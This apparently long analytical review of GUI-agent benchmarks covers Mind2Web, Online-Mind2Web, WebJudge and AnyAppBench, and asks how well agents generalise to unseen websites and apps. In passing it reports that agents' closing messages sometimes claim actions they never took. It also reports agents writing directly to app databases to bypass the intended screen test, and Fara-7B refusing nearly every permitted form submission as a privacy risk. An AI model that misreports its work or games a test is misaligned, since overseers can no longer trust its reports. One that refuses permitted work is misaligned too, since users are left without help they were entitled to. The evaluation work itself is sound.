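HTML-T5-XL was 6.6 points better on websites it had been trained on and 8.4 points worse on unseen ones. ScribeAgent scored the same on all three test sets, as we would expect if the sets were about equally hard and the division between them made no difference for a model trained on other data. Scribe's users record tasks on large public sites such as Amazon, so ScribeAgent's training data may have included some Mind2Web websites, but there is no obvious reason for the overlap to favour one test set.

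Estimates of how much harder the unseen websites are thus range from zero points, based on ScribeAgent, to about six, based on GPT-4 on the small samples. The models fine-tuned on Mind2Web lost 13 to 15 points on unseen websites, so more than half of that gap probably comes from an advantage on familiar ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence of how well current agents perform, but the same kind of advantage can affect any comparison between familiar and unseen websites.

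### Completed tasks

The fine-tuned Flan-T5 models completed so few tasks that a handful of successes determines whether the gap between familiar and unseen websites also appears in their completion rates. The XL model completed 5.2% of tasks on familiar websites (13 of 252) and 5.1% on unseen ones (9 of 177), while the middle-sized model completed 7.1% (18 tasks) and 1.1% (2 tasks). The XL model's nearly equal rates are therefore no evidence that it generalised well.

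Both of the larger model's rates are much higher than its step success would suggest. If every task had 7.3 steps and each step succeeded independently, the rates would be:

$$0.52^{7.3} \approx 0.8\% \qquad\qquad 0.389^{7.3} \approx 0.1\%$$

The actual rates are about 6 and 50 times as high, because correct steps cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the model gets 90% of steps right in a tenth of the tasks and about 48% in the rest. Its average is still 52%, but it completes about 5% of all tasks, nearly all of them from the easy tenth. Differences in task length also raise the completion rate. At 52% per step, the model would complete a two-step task 27% of the time and a 14-step task almost never.

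Task success in this test therefore depends mostly on the easiest and shortest tasks, and little on how the model performs on a typical page. Step success is the better measure of the gap here, provided the test marks the steps correctly.

### Correct actions marked wrong

Mind2Web compares each action with the one the annotator recorded. Deng and colleagues also accepted the nearest clickable element around the recorded one, and the visible parts inside it, but Shen and colleagues still found several kinds of correct action that were scored as wrong. Their agent sometimes chose a smaller element inside the right one, or a different control with the same function, such as the number of the next page instead of the "next" button. It also tended to click on a text field before typing, whereas the expected action in Mind2Web is to type straight away.

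They rescored the agent with looser rules. An element now counted as correct if it lay inside the right one or had the same type and text, and a click on a text field counted as typing. The rules made little difference when the ranker had matched the agent's choice to a candidate, but a large one when the agent had to name the element without that help:

| ScribeAgent 32B, without the ranker | Original step success | Rescored |
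|---|---|---|
| Familiar websites | 35.6% | 52.0% |
| Unseen websites | 32.5% | 59.8% |
| Unseen domains | 37.3% | 52.9% |

The agent scored 3.1 points lower on unseen websites than on familiar ones under the original rules, but 7.8 points higher under the looser rules. A small gap can evidently depend on how the test treats equivalent controls.

The looser rules are probably too generous. A page of forty restaurants may have forty buttons labelled "Reserve", all with the same type and text, and only one books the right table. Shen and colleagues also rescored only their own agent. A model trained on Mind2Web learns habits such as typing without clicking first, so it would probably gain less from the looser rules. These results don't show how much of its 13-point gap would remain.

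Even if all equivalent controls were marked perfectly, the order of steps would still be a problem. Someone booking a flight can enter either the destination or the date first, but the recording contains only one order. In *GUI Agents*, a survey first published in 2024, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with step-by-step scoring, because it is hard to label each step and still allow for other routes to the goal.

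Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by running four systems on the same 90 tasks, first against the recordings and then on the live websites, where a person judged whether the system had completed each task. They updated dates that had passed and replaced tasks that the websites no longer supported.

| | Task success on recordings | Task success on live websites |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 4.4% | 8.9% |
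| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, element chosen from a list | 3.3% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, element identified by people | 13.3% | 51.1% |

The fine-tuned model completed 4 tasks on the recordings and 8 on the live websites, while SeeAct with the list completed 3 and 34. On the live websites, SeeAct could take its own route and recover from mistakes. The fine-tuned model had learned to reproduce the annotators' steps, which earned credit in the recorded test. The live rates combine tasks from all three test sets, so we can't tell from them whether SeeAct still did worse on unseen websites when it could choose its own route.

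## Scores on live websites and what counts as unseen

Websites change, so recordings of them go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks about two years after the dataset came out. By then, 47% had become impossible or could no longer be completed by the recorded route.

Even a recent recording limits an agent, because it holds only part of the website. If the agent opens a menu that the annotator left closed, the menu's contents may be missing. A live test avoids this problem. Unlike Mind2Web's step-by-step scoring, it also gives credit for any valid route to the goal and makes the agent deal with its own earlier mistakes.

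A live test can still be too easy. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a widely used test on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

### How Online-Mind2Web works

Xue and colleagues then assembled a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They took 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, added 34 from a related live benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. Each task starts on a given website, and they told agents not to use Google.

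Online-Mind2Web excludes both websites that block bots and tasks that have more than one reasonable interpretation. Like its predecessor, Mind2Web, it therefore mainly measures whether an agent can carry out a stated goal.

The difficulty levels depend on how many steps a person needed. The success rates for SeeAct and Claude below come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that tracks published scores:

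| Level | Steps | Tasks | Google search agent (100 tasks) | SeeAct with GPT-4o | Claude Computer Use 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–5 | 83 | about 50% | 60.2% | 90.4% |
| Medium | 6–10 | 143 | 18% | 25.2% | 49.0% |
| Hard | 11 or more | 74 | 3% | 8.1% | 32.4% |

At least two people judged each run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements. Since this is slow and expensive, Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It uses a language model to list the task's requirements, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant. The model then rates each screenshot for relevance and discards the irrelevant ones, because a long run can produce more than 100. Finally, it uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, which sometimes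 reports actions the agent didn't take.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from theirs by only 3.8 percentage points on average, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. For OpenAI's agent Operator, the published percentages correspond to 184 successes as judged by people and 175 as judged by WebJudge, with different verdicts on 49 runs. WebJudge must therefore have rejected 29 runs that people accepted and accepted 20 that people rejected.

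In the first human-judged tests, in spring 2025, Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. Four other agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of these was SeeAct, which was already more than a year old. Scores on WebVoyager are higher partly because its tasks are easier and partly because its automatic judge reads the agents' closing messages and often accepts false claims in them.

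Errors with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures, and navigation errors another 19.6%. Operator often overlooked a price limit or date range in the instruction, or entered the wrong one. Xue and colleagues count both as filter errors, although an overlooked limit means the agent lost part of the goal, while a wrong entry can also result from trouble with a control such as a price slider.

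### Scores since then

Small models have improved quickly. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, reported 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web for a Microsoft model with seven billion parameters. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, reported 63.4% for its nine-billion-parameter successor and 72.3% for a version with 27 billion. Some proprietary agents have much higher published scores, but their developers used different judges:

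| System | Date of report | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | November 2025 | WebJudge | 34.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | June 2026 | WebJudge | 63.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 27B | June 2026 | WebJudge | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4, run by Microsoft | June 2026 | WebJudge | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4, run by OpenAI | March 2026 | OpenAI's choice | 92.8% |
| Browser Use Cloud | by April 2026 | Developer's own | 97.0% |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | undated | People | 97.3% |
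| Hark Handoff | undated | People | 97.7% |

The 92.8% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and the last two scores come from Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, a company page where developers can submit agents for human judging. Steel.dev lists the Browser Use score and notes that it came from a different judge than OpenAI's, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

The two GPT-5.4 scores differ by 9.4 points even though the underlying model is the same. The judge and the harness may each account for some of the difference. Microsoft's harness barred the model from typing long web addresses that jump straight to a page of results, because the researchers wanted examples from which a smaller model could learn to use the page itself. The scores of an earlier model, GPT-5, varied even more, from 57.7% in the Microsoft group's own agent to 42.3% in SeeAct, according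 to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison run from Princeton. That 42.3% was the best of 22 results there. The maintainers have since paused adding new models to *Online Mind2Web*, the leaderboard's page for this benchmark, which leaves one fewer source of scores from a shared setup.

Four systems on Steel.dev's list have scores from both people and WebJudge:

| System | People | WebJudge |
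|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

For three of them, WebJudge's score is 12 to 14 points lower than the human score, far more than the average difference of 3.8 in the original tests. The ranking also changes, with Claude 4.5 last under human judges and second under WebJudge. Yutori reported the human scores in a comparison of its own product with competitors, so they warrant some caution. Fara-1.5 might also score higher with human judges, but the differences vary too much for a standard correction.

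WebVoyager's judge tends to overestimate success. It gave Fara-7B a success rate of 73.5%, while human reviewers at the browser company Browserbase found 62%.

For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues also had an automatic judge sort the errors that agents made on Online-Mind2Web. A run can contain several errors. The percentages appear to cover only runs in which the judge found at least one, since GPT-5.4 completed most of its tasks:

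| Error | Fara-1.5, 9B | Fara-1.5, 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an entirely wrong product, place or service | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Entered a wrong value or broke a condition | 33.8% | 27.5% | 17.0% |
| Identified the right target but missed it | 46.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Skipped part of the task or stopped early | 76.3% | 74.9% | 80.3% |

When instructions were complete, agents hardly ever pursued an entirely different goal from the user's. They much more often violated individual conditions in the request, as Operator had. Missed clicks were also common, but many of them may have been harmless because an agent on a live website can often click again.

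### When a website counts as unseen

Unlike Mind2Web, Online-Mind2Web has no training set, so whether one of its websites is unseen depends on each agent's training data.

The Microsoft group describes its data in more detail than most developers do, but it is still uncertain which websites count as unseen. For Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues generated 145,603 trajectories that visited 70,117 web domains. For Fara-1.5, a language model wrote tasks for live websites, GPT-5.4 attempted them, and automatic checks removed runs that were incorrect or inefficient, or in which the agent went ahead without permission it needed. The Fara-1.5 models then learned to imitate the remaining runs, along with runs on artificial websites, and also trained on other data.

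The researchers chose the live websites for Fara-1.5's training data from 18 categories, such as travel and online shopping, and gave popular sites more weight. They describe several filters for unsuitable tasks but don't mention excluding the 136 websites in Online-Mind2Web. Because those sites are popular too, the training data probably includes many of them. The scores of 63.4% and 72.3% are therefore not evidence of success on unseen websites.

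The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, asks developers not to train on the benchmark's 300 tasks, but its rules do not exclude training on other tasks on the same sites. An agent could be trained on hundreds of bookings on a travel site and then tested on the same site.

Developers of proprietary agents generally don't disclose which websites they trained on. Pretraining data may also include a popular site's pages, its help articles and other people's instructions for using it. The test is also becoming more familiar. Three quarters of its tasks come from Mind2Web or its live successor, and Steel.dev lists two teams that have published their runs of all 300 tasks, so later models may have been trained on those solutions.

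An average score can hide a large difference between familiar and unseen sites. Suppose an agent completes 291 of the 300 tasks, or 97%, and that 60 of the tasks are on websites that were not in its training data. If all nine failures are among those 60, it completes 100% of tasks on familiar sites and 85% on unseen ones, a gap of 15 points. If the failures are spread evenly across the tasks, there is no gap. If the agent trained on all 136 websites, its score doesn't measure performance on unseen ones.

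A high average may also reflect good generalisation. OpenAI quotes a customer who used GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 portals for homeowners' associations and property taxes. The customer reports a 95% success rate on the first attempt, up from roughly 73–79% with earlier computer-use models. The model is unlikely to have been trained on most of those portals, although many may run on the same few software packages. This is weak evidence because it comes from a testimonial in a product announcement, with no published method, but it covers the kind of obscure website that tests of popular sites leave out.

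### What a valid test needs

A tester can be sure that a website is new to an agent only if the site was created or redesigned after the agent's training ended. A redesign is particularly useful because people still use the site for the same purposes, so the tester can run the same version of the agent on the same tasks before and after the change. A drop in success is then more likely to come from the new design, though the new site may also be harder for everyone.

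The test also needs matching tasks on familiar websites. AnyAppBench, a benchmark that gives agents the same tasks in different applications, follows this principle. Matching the wording of tasks isn't enough, because, as Xue and colleagues point out, the same task can be much harder on one site than on another. A group of people who know neither site could provide a baseline:

$$\text{cost of unfamiliarity} = (A_f - A_n) - (P_f - P_n)$$

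Here $A_f$ and $A_n$ are the agent's success rates on familiar and new websites, and $P_f$ and $P_n$ are people's success rates on the same two groups. If the agent completes 90% of tasks on familiar sites and 75% on new ones, and people complete 95% and 90%, the new sites are about 5 points harder in themselves. The other 10 points of the agent's 15-point gap are the estimated effect of unfamiliarity.

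Results for each website are also needed, because a few difficult sites can produce the whole gap. Online-Mind2Web has about two tasks per site, so a single site's score is usually 0%, 50% or 100%. *WebRetriever*, a newer live benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, covers more sites but also has only about two tasks for each. Its automatic judge agrees with people more than 90% of the time, but the judge's errors can still distort a comparison between familiar and new websites unless they are about equally common on both.

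The number of tasks also limits how small a gap a test can detect. If an agent completes about 80% of tasks and the test has $n$ tasks on each kind of website, the margin of error for the gap is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

Splitting Online-Mind2Web in half would leave 150 tasks on each side. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores would then be 9 points, so a 10-point gap would be barely detectable. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,400 tasks on each side. That number is an underestimate, because tasks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together.

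None of the tests in this section clearly meets all of these conditions. The Microsoft group's benchmark, WebTailBench, has 609 tasks of kinds that other tests neglect, such as job applications and shopping lists. But the tasks come from busy websites, and the researchers drew them from the same process that produced some of Fara-7B's training tasks. On the updated version, Fara-1.5's 27B model reached the correct final result in 40.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 57.4%. Both did much worse than on Online-Mind2Web, but the tasks and the judge were different, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity.

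An experiment on four WebVoyager sites comes closer to a matched comparison. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues built working replicas of the sites and trained a model on tasks inside them. They then tested it on the real sites alongside a model that had trained only on a small amount of data from other sites:

| Website | Trained on other sites | Also trained on replicas | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
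| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 12.5 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 13.5 |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 9.8 |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 10.0 |

Both models attempted the same tasks, and results are available for each site. The model trained on the replicas also had more training overall, so some of its gain may come from extra practice of any kind. A third model, given an equal amount of training on replicas of unrelated sites, would have separated the two effects. All four websites are well known, and the underlying model's pretraining data probably included them. The 10-point gain therefore estimates how much practice on a particular site adds, not how much an agent loses on a site that is entirely new to it.

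The group also built six artificial websites for tasks such as email, calendars and scheduling. A coding agent wrote each one from recordings of people using a similar site, and people usually reviewed it three to five times. Testers could use this method to build new websites after a model has finished training. They could also check a site's database to see whether the GUI agent sent the right email.

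Fara-7B, trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of new tasks in these six sites. Fara-1.5's 9B model, trained on other tasks in the same sites, completed 71.8%. Many of these tasks require sending a message or making a booking, and Fara-7B had learned to stop before doing either, so the 53-point difference cannot be attributed to unseen websites alone. In a separate test on web forms, Fara-7B scored 0% even when the user had supplied all the information and given permission to submit, because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk.

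## The same task in a different application

AnyAppBench tests phone agents on the same tasks in different apps. It is the closest benchmark so far to a matched comparison, which tests on live websites lack. Tran and colleagues released it in September 2026 and built it on AndroidWorld, a standard live test of phone agents.

### What AndroidWorld scores leave out

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) presented 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. Each task is a template with blanks for details such as names and dates, which the software fills at random. When the agent stops, a program checks the state of the device, for example whether the requested calendar event exists. The best agent at launch completed 30.6% of the tasks, and people completed 80.0%.

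*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the public AndroidWorld leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, all with self-reported scores from a single trial. These scores don't show whether an agent could do the same task in another app, because each task always uses the same app. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that AndroidWorld doesn't systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the app.

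Developers can also train agents on close copies of the test tasks. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on more than 7,000 AndroidWorld tasks made by changing details such as dates, quantities and file names. The model then completed an average of 81.0% of the benchmark's tasks over 64 runs.

An agent's score also depends on the test setup. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B completed 48.3% of the tasks on one installation of AndroidWorld and 23.3% on another, compared with the 54.3% its developer had reported. Some agents can also bypass the screen by writing directly to an app's private database. *Coati* (2026) reran several agents using only the screen, and they scored well below the roughly 90% originally reported for them. Scores from different setups are therefore hard to compare, and a fair test has to run familiar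 and unfamiliar apps in the same way.

### Changing only the app

AnyAppBench has 100 task templates, ten in each of ten categories such as calendars, maps and text messaging. Of these, 48 keep the purpose of an AndroidWorld task, and Tran and colleagues wrote the other 52. Every template runs in each app in its category, so the 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new, give 520 pairs of a task and an app.

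The instruction, its details, the starting state, the step limit and the condition for success are the same for every app. For example, an agent asked to set an alarm for 6 pm succeeds in any clock app if an alarm is switched on for that time. Clock apps store alarms differently, so the researchers wrote a separate check for each app. Some checks read the app's stored data, some read the final screen and some read both.

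All agents see a screenshot and a filtered accessibility tree and can take the same six actions: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key and wait. The researchers kept a pair only if a person could complete the task with those actions. They chose all the apps before testing any agent and dropped candidates whose interfaces were nearly identical to those of other apps.

To calculate the gap, they average an app's results over its tasks and repeated runs, then average over apps:

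$$\Delta_{\text{app}} = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{\text{new apps}} SR_{\rho} \;-\; \frac{1}{11}\sum_{\text{original apps}} SR_{\rho}$$

Here $SR_{\rho}$ is the success rate in app $\rho$. Each app counts equally, however many apps its category has. A negative result means agents did worse in the new apps, so the generalisation gap is the same number with the sign reversed.

### Results in original and new apps

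Tran and colleagues tested 13 agents. In two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1 planned the steps and a separate grounding model located the controls. The other 11 completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a gap of 11.4 points (95% interval: 9.1 to 14.1). Across all 13 agents, the success rate was 43.6% in the original apps and 31.4% in the new ones.

The researchers also reported the inherited and newly written tasks separately. These are the results for six of the agents, in percent:

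| Agent | Inherited tasks: original apps | Inherited tasks: new apps | New tasks: original apps | New tasks: new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| UI-Voyager | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 27.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
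| Average of all 13 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

Every agent did worse in the new apps on both kinds of task. The average drop was 13.3 points for inherited tasks and 13.8 for new ones, so training on AndroidWorld's particular tasks can't explain the whole gap.

It probably explains much of UI-Voyager's gap. That agent lost 25.3 points on inherited tasks but only 4.1 on new ones, mainly because it was already poor at the new tasks in the original apps. Qwen3-VL-8B is a useful comparison because Lin and colleagues trained UI-Voyager from a smaller model of the same family with a similar published AndroidWorld score. On inherited tasks, UI-Voyager's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B was 33.2 points in the original apps and 10.9 in the new ones. On newly written tasks in the original apps, it was only 1.8 points. UI-Voyager's training seems to have taught it particular tasks in particular apps, and about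 a third of that advantage carried over when the app changed.

A separate grounding model did not reliably help. With one, Gemini's drop on inherited tasks shrank from 29.0 to 12.8 points, but its drop on new tasks grew from 20.1 to 27.3.

The size of the drop also depends heavily on the category. The table below gives averages for all 13 agents, calculated from the published results for each app:

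| Category | Original apps | New apps | Range across new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do lists | 40% | 27% | 23–33% |
| Notes | 38% | 25% | 18–34% |
| Finance | 33% | 20% | 14–24% |
| Music | 34% | 20% | 12–29% |
| Calendar | 32% | 19% | 11–37% |
| Text messaging | 74% | 65% | 59–71% |
| File managers | 48% | 45% | 32–57% |
| Maps | 33% | 36% | 34–38% |
| Contacts | 70% | 31% | 14–49% |
| Clock | 83% | 53% | 31–68% |

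Agents' performance dropped most in contact and clock apps, where the original apps are Google's. In maps, they did slightly better in the new apps. New apps in the same category often differ from each other by more than the overall 11-point gap between original and new apps. An agent's success at saving a contact may therefore depend more on which unfamiliar app it gets than on whether the app is unfamiliar.

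The paper is also inconsistent about which clock app is the AndroidWorld original. It is Google Clock in the tables of results for each app, but in the list of apps Google Clock is new and another app, Clock, is the original. Averaged over all ten categories, the gap for the 13 agents is about 15 points with Google Clock as the original and about 10 with Clock. The published figure is 12.2. A single app can change the result this much because there are only 11 originals. Averages calculated from the app tables don't exactly match the published ones for inherited and new tasks either, but the drops are similar in size.

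The direction of the result is more certain. In the five categories analysed in most detail (text messaging, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks), agents did better in the original app on 39 of 50 tasks, worse on ten and equally well on one. The gap in those categories ranged from 15.3 to 18.6 points across three runs.

The newest models in the test were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1. Newer models score well on other phone tests. *Trace2World* (2026) lists 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.4% for Kimi K3 on a version of *MobileWorld* where agents work only through the screen. Those scores aren't for the same task in different apps, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

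### Whether the new apps are simply harder

A gap in accuracy between two groups of apps could simply mean that the second group is harder to use. AnyAppBench rules out impossible tasks, since a person completed every task in every app. But Tran and colleagues don't report how often people failed, how long they took or how many steps they needed. A task that takes four obvious taps in one app and fifteen in another, some of them in hidden menus, would pass the check in both. The formula for the effect of unfamiliarity requires subtracting the difference in difficulty, which can't be done without people's success rates.

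The choice of apps may have made the new group harder. The researchers looked for varied interfaces and excluded near-duplicates, which probably favoured unusual designs. The original apps had already passed AndroidWorld's selection, and some, such as Google Contacts, are polished apps that come with many phones.

Difficulty alone does not easily explain some results. In the clock app Chrono, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed all 30 of their runs, while the much smaller MAI-UI-8B completed 26 of 30. Gemini completed 28 of 30 when a separate model located the controls, so it evidently could work out what to do. The two stronger models' failure seems to reflect a specific problem with finding or pressing controls in Chrono, or a fault in the test setup.

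*OpenApps* (2025) tests agents on six simple apps, such as a messenger and a calendar, whose appearance and content researchers can change. Many agents' success rates fluctuated by more than 50% across versions of the same app. Some of the differences in difficulty between AnyAppBench's new apps may therefore come from details of presentation that would also make a familiar app harder.

The agents' training data is also unknown, so the "new" apps may not be unseen. Gemini's training data may include thousands of screenshots and help pages for Google Contacts. It may also include some of the new apps, many of which are public open-source projects. On Mind2Web, models that were not fine-tuned on the familiar websites gave a rough estimate of how much harder the unseen ones were, but AnyAppBench has no agents known to be equally unfamiliar with both sets of apps.

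Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model not trained specifically for phone control, comes closest to such a comparison. Its score fell by about 13 points on both inherited and new tasks, close to the average drop for all agents. This suggests that much of the gap doesn't depend on special training with AndroidWorld. Harder apps, broader exposure to well-known apps, or both could explain that part of the gap.

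*CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes a stricter design called AndroidWorld-Generalization, which separates new versions of a task, new task templates and new apps. Researchers who control an agent's training this way know which apps it has practised on, but the other apps may still be harder.

### Giving the agent a list of sub-goals

Because the instruction is the same in every app, a fixed misunderstanding of its words can't cause the gap in accuracy between apps. An agent that always took "mark as favourite" to mean "add to a group" would fail equally in the original and new apps. But a new app could still cause a misunderstanding. If it has a star for favourites and a separate list of "VIP" contacts, an agent might think the user means the VIP list.

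Tran and colleagues tested whether agents needed help breaking the task into parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from the instruction alone, without seeing the app. For adding a favourite contact, the list might include starting a new contact, entering the name and number, saving the contact and marking it as a favourite. The list contained no button names or positions and was the same for every app. The researchers put it at the start of the agent's prompt and reran the task from the same starting state with the same check.

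They did this with five small agents (UI-Venus-7B, GUI-Owl-7B, MAI-UI-8B, UI-Voyager and Qwen3-VL-8B) and compared 5,165 pairs of runs. They analysed two groups of five categories separately. In text messaging, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks, the list helped a little:

| | All apps | Original apps | New apps | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.8% | 49.4% | 34.5% | 14.9 |
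| Instruction and sub-goals | 40.9% | 55.6% | 36.8% | 18.8 |
| Change in points | +3.2 | +6.2 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

The overall improvement has a 95% interval of 0.3 to 6.1 points, so it may be very small. Most of it came from UI-Venus-7B, which gained 9.6 points, while the other agents gained between 0.7 and 2.4. The change in the gap is much less certain. Its interval is −4.4 to +13.1, so the sub-goals could have widened the gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

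In to-do, notes, finance, music and calendar apps, the list of sub-goals lowered agents' success rate from 18.3% to 14.8%, a drop of 3.5 points (interval 2.0 to 5.0). Calendar apps had the largest drop of any category, at 7.3 points, and Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest of any model, at 10.7. The gap between the original and new apps narrowed in these categories, but only because success fell more in the original apps, where agents had been doing better (6.3 points, against 2.8 in the new ones). Across all ten categories, the sub-goals turned 402 failures into successes and 431 successes into failures.

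The researchers ran the second group of categories on separate infrastructure, and its baseline scores aren't always close to the main results. In Tasks.org, the original to-do app, the five agents completed 18% of tasks without sub-goals, compared with about 52% in the main test. Each run with sub-goals still has a matching run without them on the same setup, so comparing the two can be fair, but the gap between the baselines is large enough to warrant caution about this group's success rates.

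Giving agents a sensible list of sub-goals hardly helped them in new apps, so trouble turning the instruction into sub-goals was probably not the main reason they failed there. Tran and colleagues conclude that agents still lacked the knowledge to carry out the sub-goals in an unfamiliar interface, such as where to find each control. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only indirectly.

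Nobody established that the lists were correct and complete. A general list can also conflict with an app. For example, a list may put saving a contact before marking it as a favourite, while the app offers the star only while the contact is being edited. An agent that follows the list may then look for an option that has disappeared. Small models may also follow a long prompt less well, whatever it contains. The five agents had between four and eight billion parameters, so the results don't show how Gemini or GPT-5.1 would respond to the lists.

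The experiment also doesn't separate knowledge of an app's workflow from grounding. An agent can know that it must save the contact but not that this app requires it to choose an account first. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving one group of agents the correct steps for that app and another group both the steps and the location of each control. If the steps alone closed the accuracy gap, the agents had lacked knowledge of the workflow, but if they also needed the locations, grounding was at least part of the problem.

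In one recorded example from the benchmark, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact for Jack White with a given phone number and mark it as a favourite. It did this in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it entered the name and number and never finished saving and marking the contact. It had clearly understood part of the goal, and its success in Google Contacts suggests that it understood the rest. But the outcome alone doesn't show whether it failed to find the save button, thought it had already saved the contact or lost track of the final step.

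### What the failure labels can show

Tran and colleagues used AI judges to look for such reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each of 4,529 failed runs in the first five categories one of six labels: planning, grounding, a mixture of the two, execution or tooling, a problem with the environment or the success check, and unknown. "Execution or tooling" means that the agent had a valid plan and target but its software failed, for instance by producing a malformed command. A second model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, labelled the same runs.

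The two judges chose the same label only 25.9% of the time, barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.056). For almost every agent, Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed them to grounding and execution. Part of the disagreement may arise because Gemini could review every screenshot from a run, whereas Qwen received at most six.

People labelled a sample of 559 failures from all ten categories. Gemini's six-way labels matched theirs 45.1% of the time and Qwen's 36.4%. Tran and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a simpler division, with planning, grounding and mixed errors in one group and everything else in the other. On this division, Gemini matched the human labels 75.3% of the time and Qwen 68.6%. However, people put 396 of the 559 failures, or 71%, in the first group, so a judge that always chose that group would have outperformed Qwen and come within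 five points of Gemini.

The human labels are uncertain too. Each failure has only one label, so the researchers couldn't measure how often labellers agree. Different people labelled different categories, so we can't tell whether differences between categories come from the apps or the labellers. People chose planning for 15% of failures in to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars, but for 45% in the other five categories. They also marked 62 failures as possible problems with the app, emulator, network or success check, so some failures may not have been caused by the agent.

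The "planning" category, like the broad category in *MobileBench-OL*, groups together choosing the wrong sub-goal, omitting a required step and stopping too early. Even perfect labels would therefore not show how often agents misunderstood the user.

The judges did broadly agree that trouble operating the interface accounted for a larger share of failures in new apps. Gemini labelled 11.3% of failures as execution or tooling in the original apps and 18.3% in the new ones, while the share Qwen labelled as grounding rose from 42.2% to 46.7%. These labels aren't equivalent, though, because Gemini's also covers faults in the agent's software.

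## Why agents miss controls when the screen changes

Tran and colleagues note that the mix of failure types in AnyAppBench depended partly on the app. But an AI judge's label for a failed run is weak evidence of whether the agent looked for the wrong control or missed the right one. Tests that change the screen and ask for a single click provide clearer evidence.

### From an intended step to a click

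Suppose the agent booking a table has decided to set the party size to four. It first needs a description of its target, such as "the party-size menu next to the time". It then has to find the parts of the screen that could fit that description, perhaps three white boxes for the date, the time and the party size. Finally, it picks one and outputs the element's identifier or a pair of coordinates. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents that give each click as a position on a grid numbered from 0 to 999, which software then converts to pixels.

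MindAct, the agent from the original Mind2Web tests, had an explicit list of candidate elements. Many newer models predict coordinates directly from the screenshot and the instruction, so they leave no record of candidate elements.

On familiar screens, a model can choose the right control by its position rather than its function. If the party size was always the third box from the left in the training data, the model may have learned to click the third box. It would then open the wrong menu on a site where the third box sets the time. Tests on familiar sites can't detect this problem, because choosing by position and choosing by function produce the same clicks there.

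Appearance can mislead a model in the same way. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that confuses the formula bar in Google Sheets with a browser's search bar. Both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

### The same page with a different look

To test for such habits, Wang and colleagues took 390 single steps from archived Mind2Web pages and made three altered versions of each page. One had a random design theme and a different button order, another was at 70% zoom, and the third had smaller text. The researchers checked every step by hand and kept it only if the target was correct and the instruction unambiguous in all four versions.

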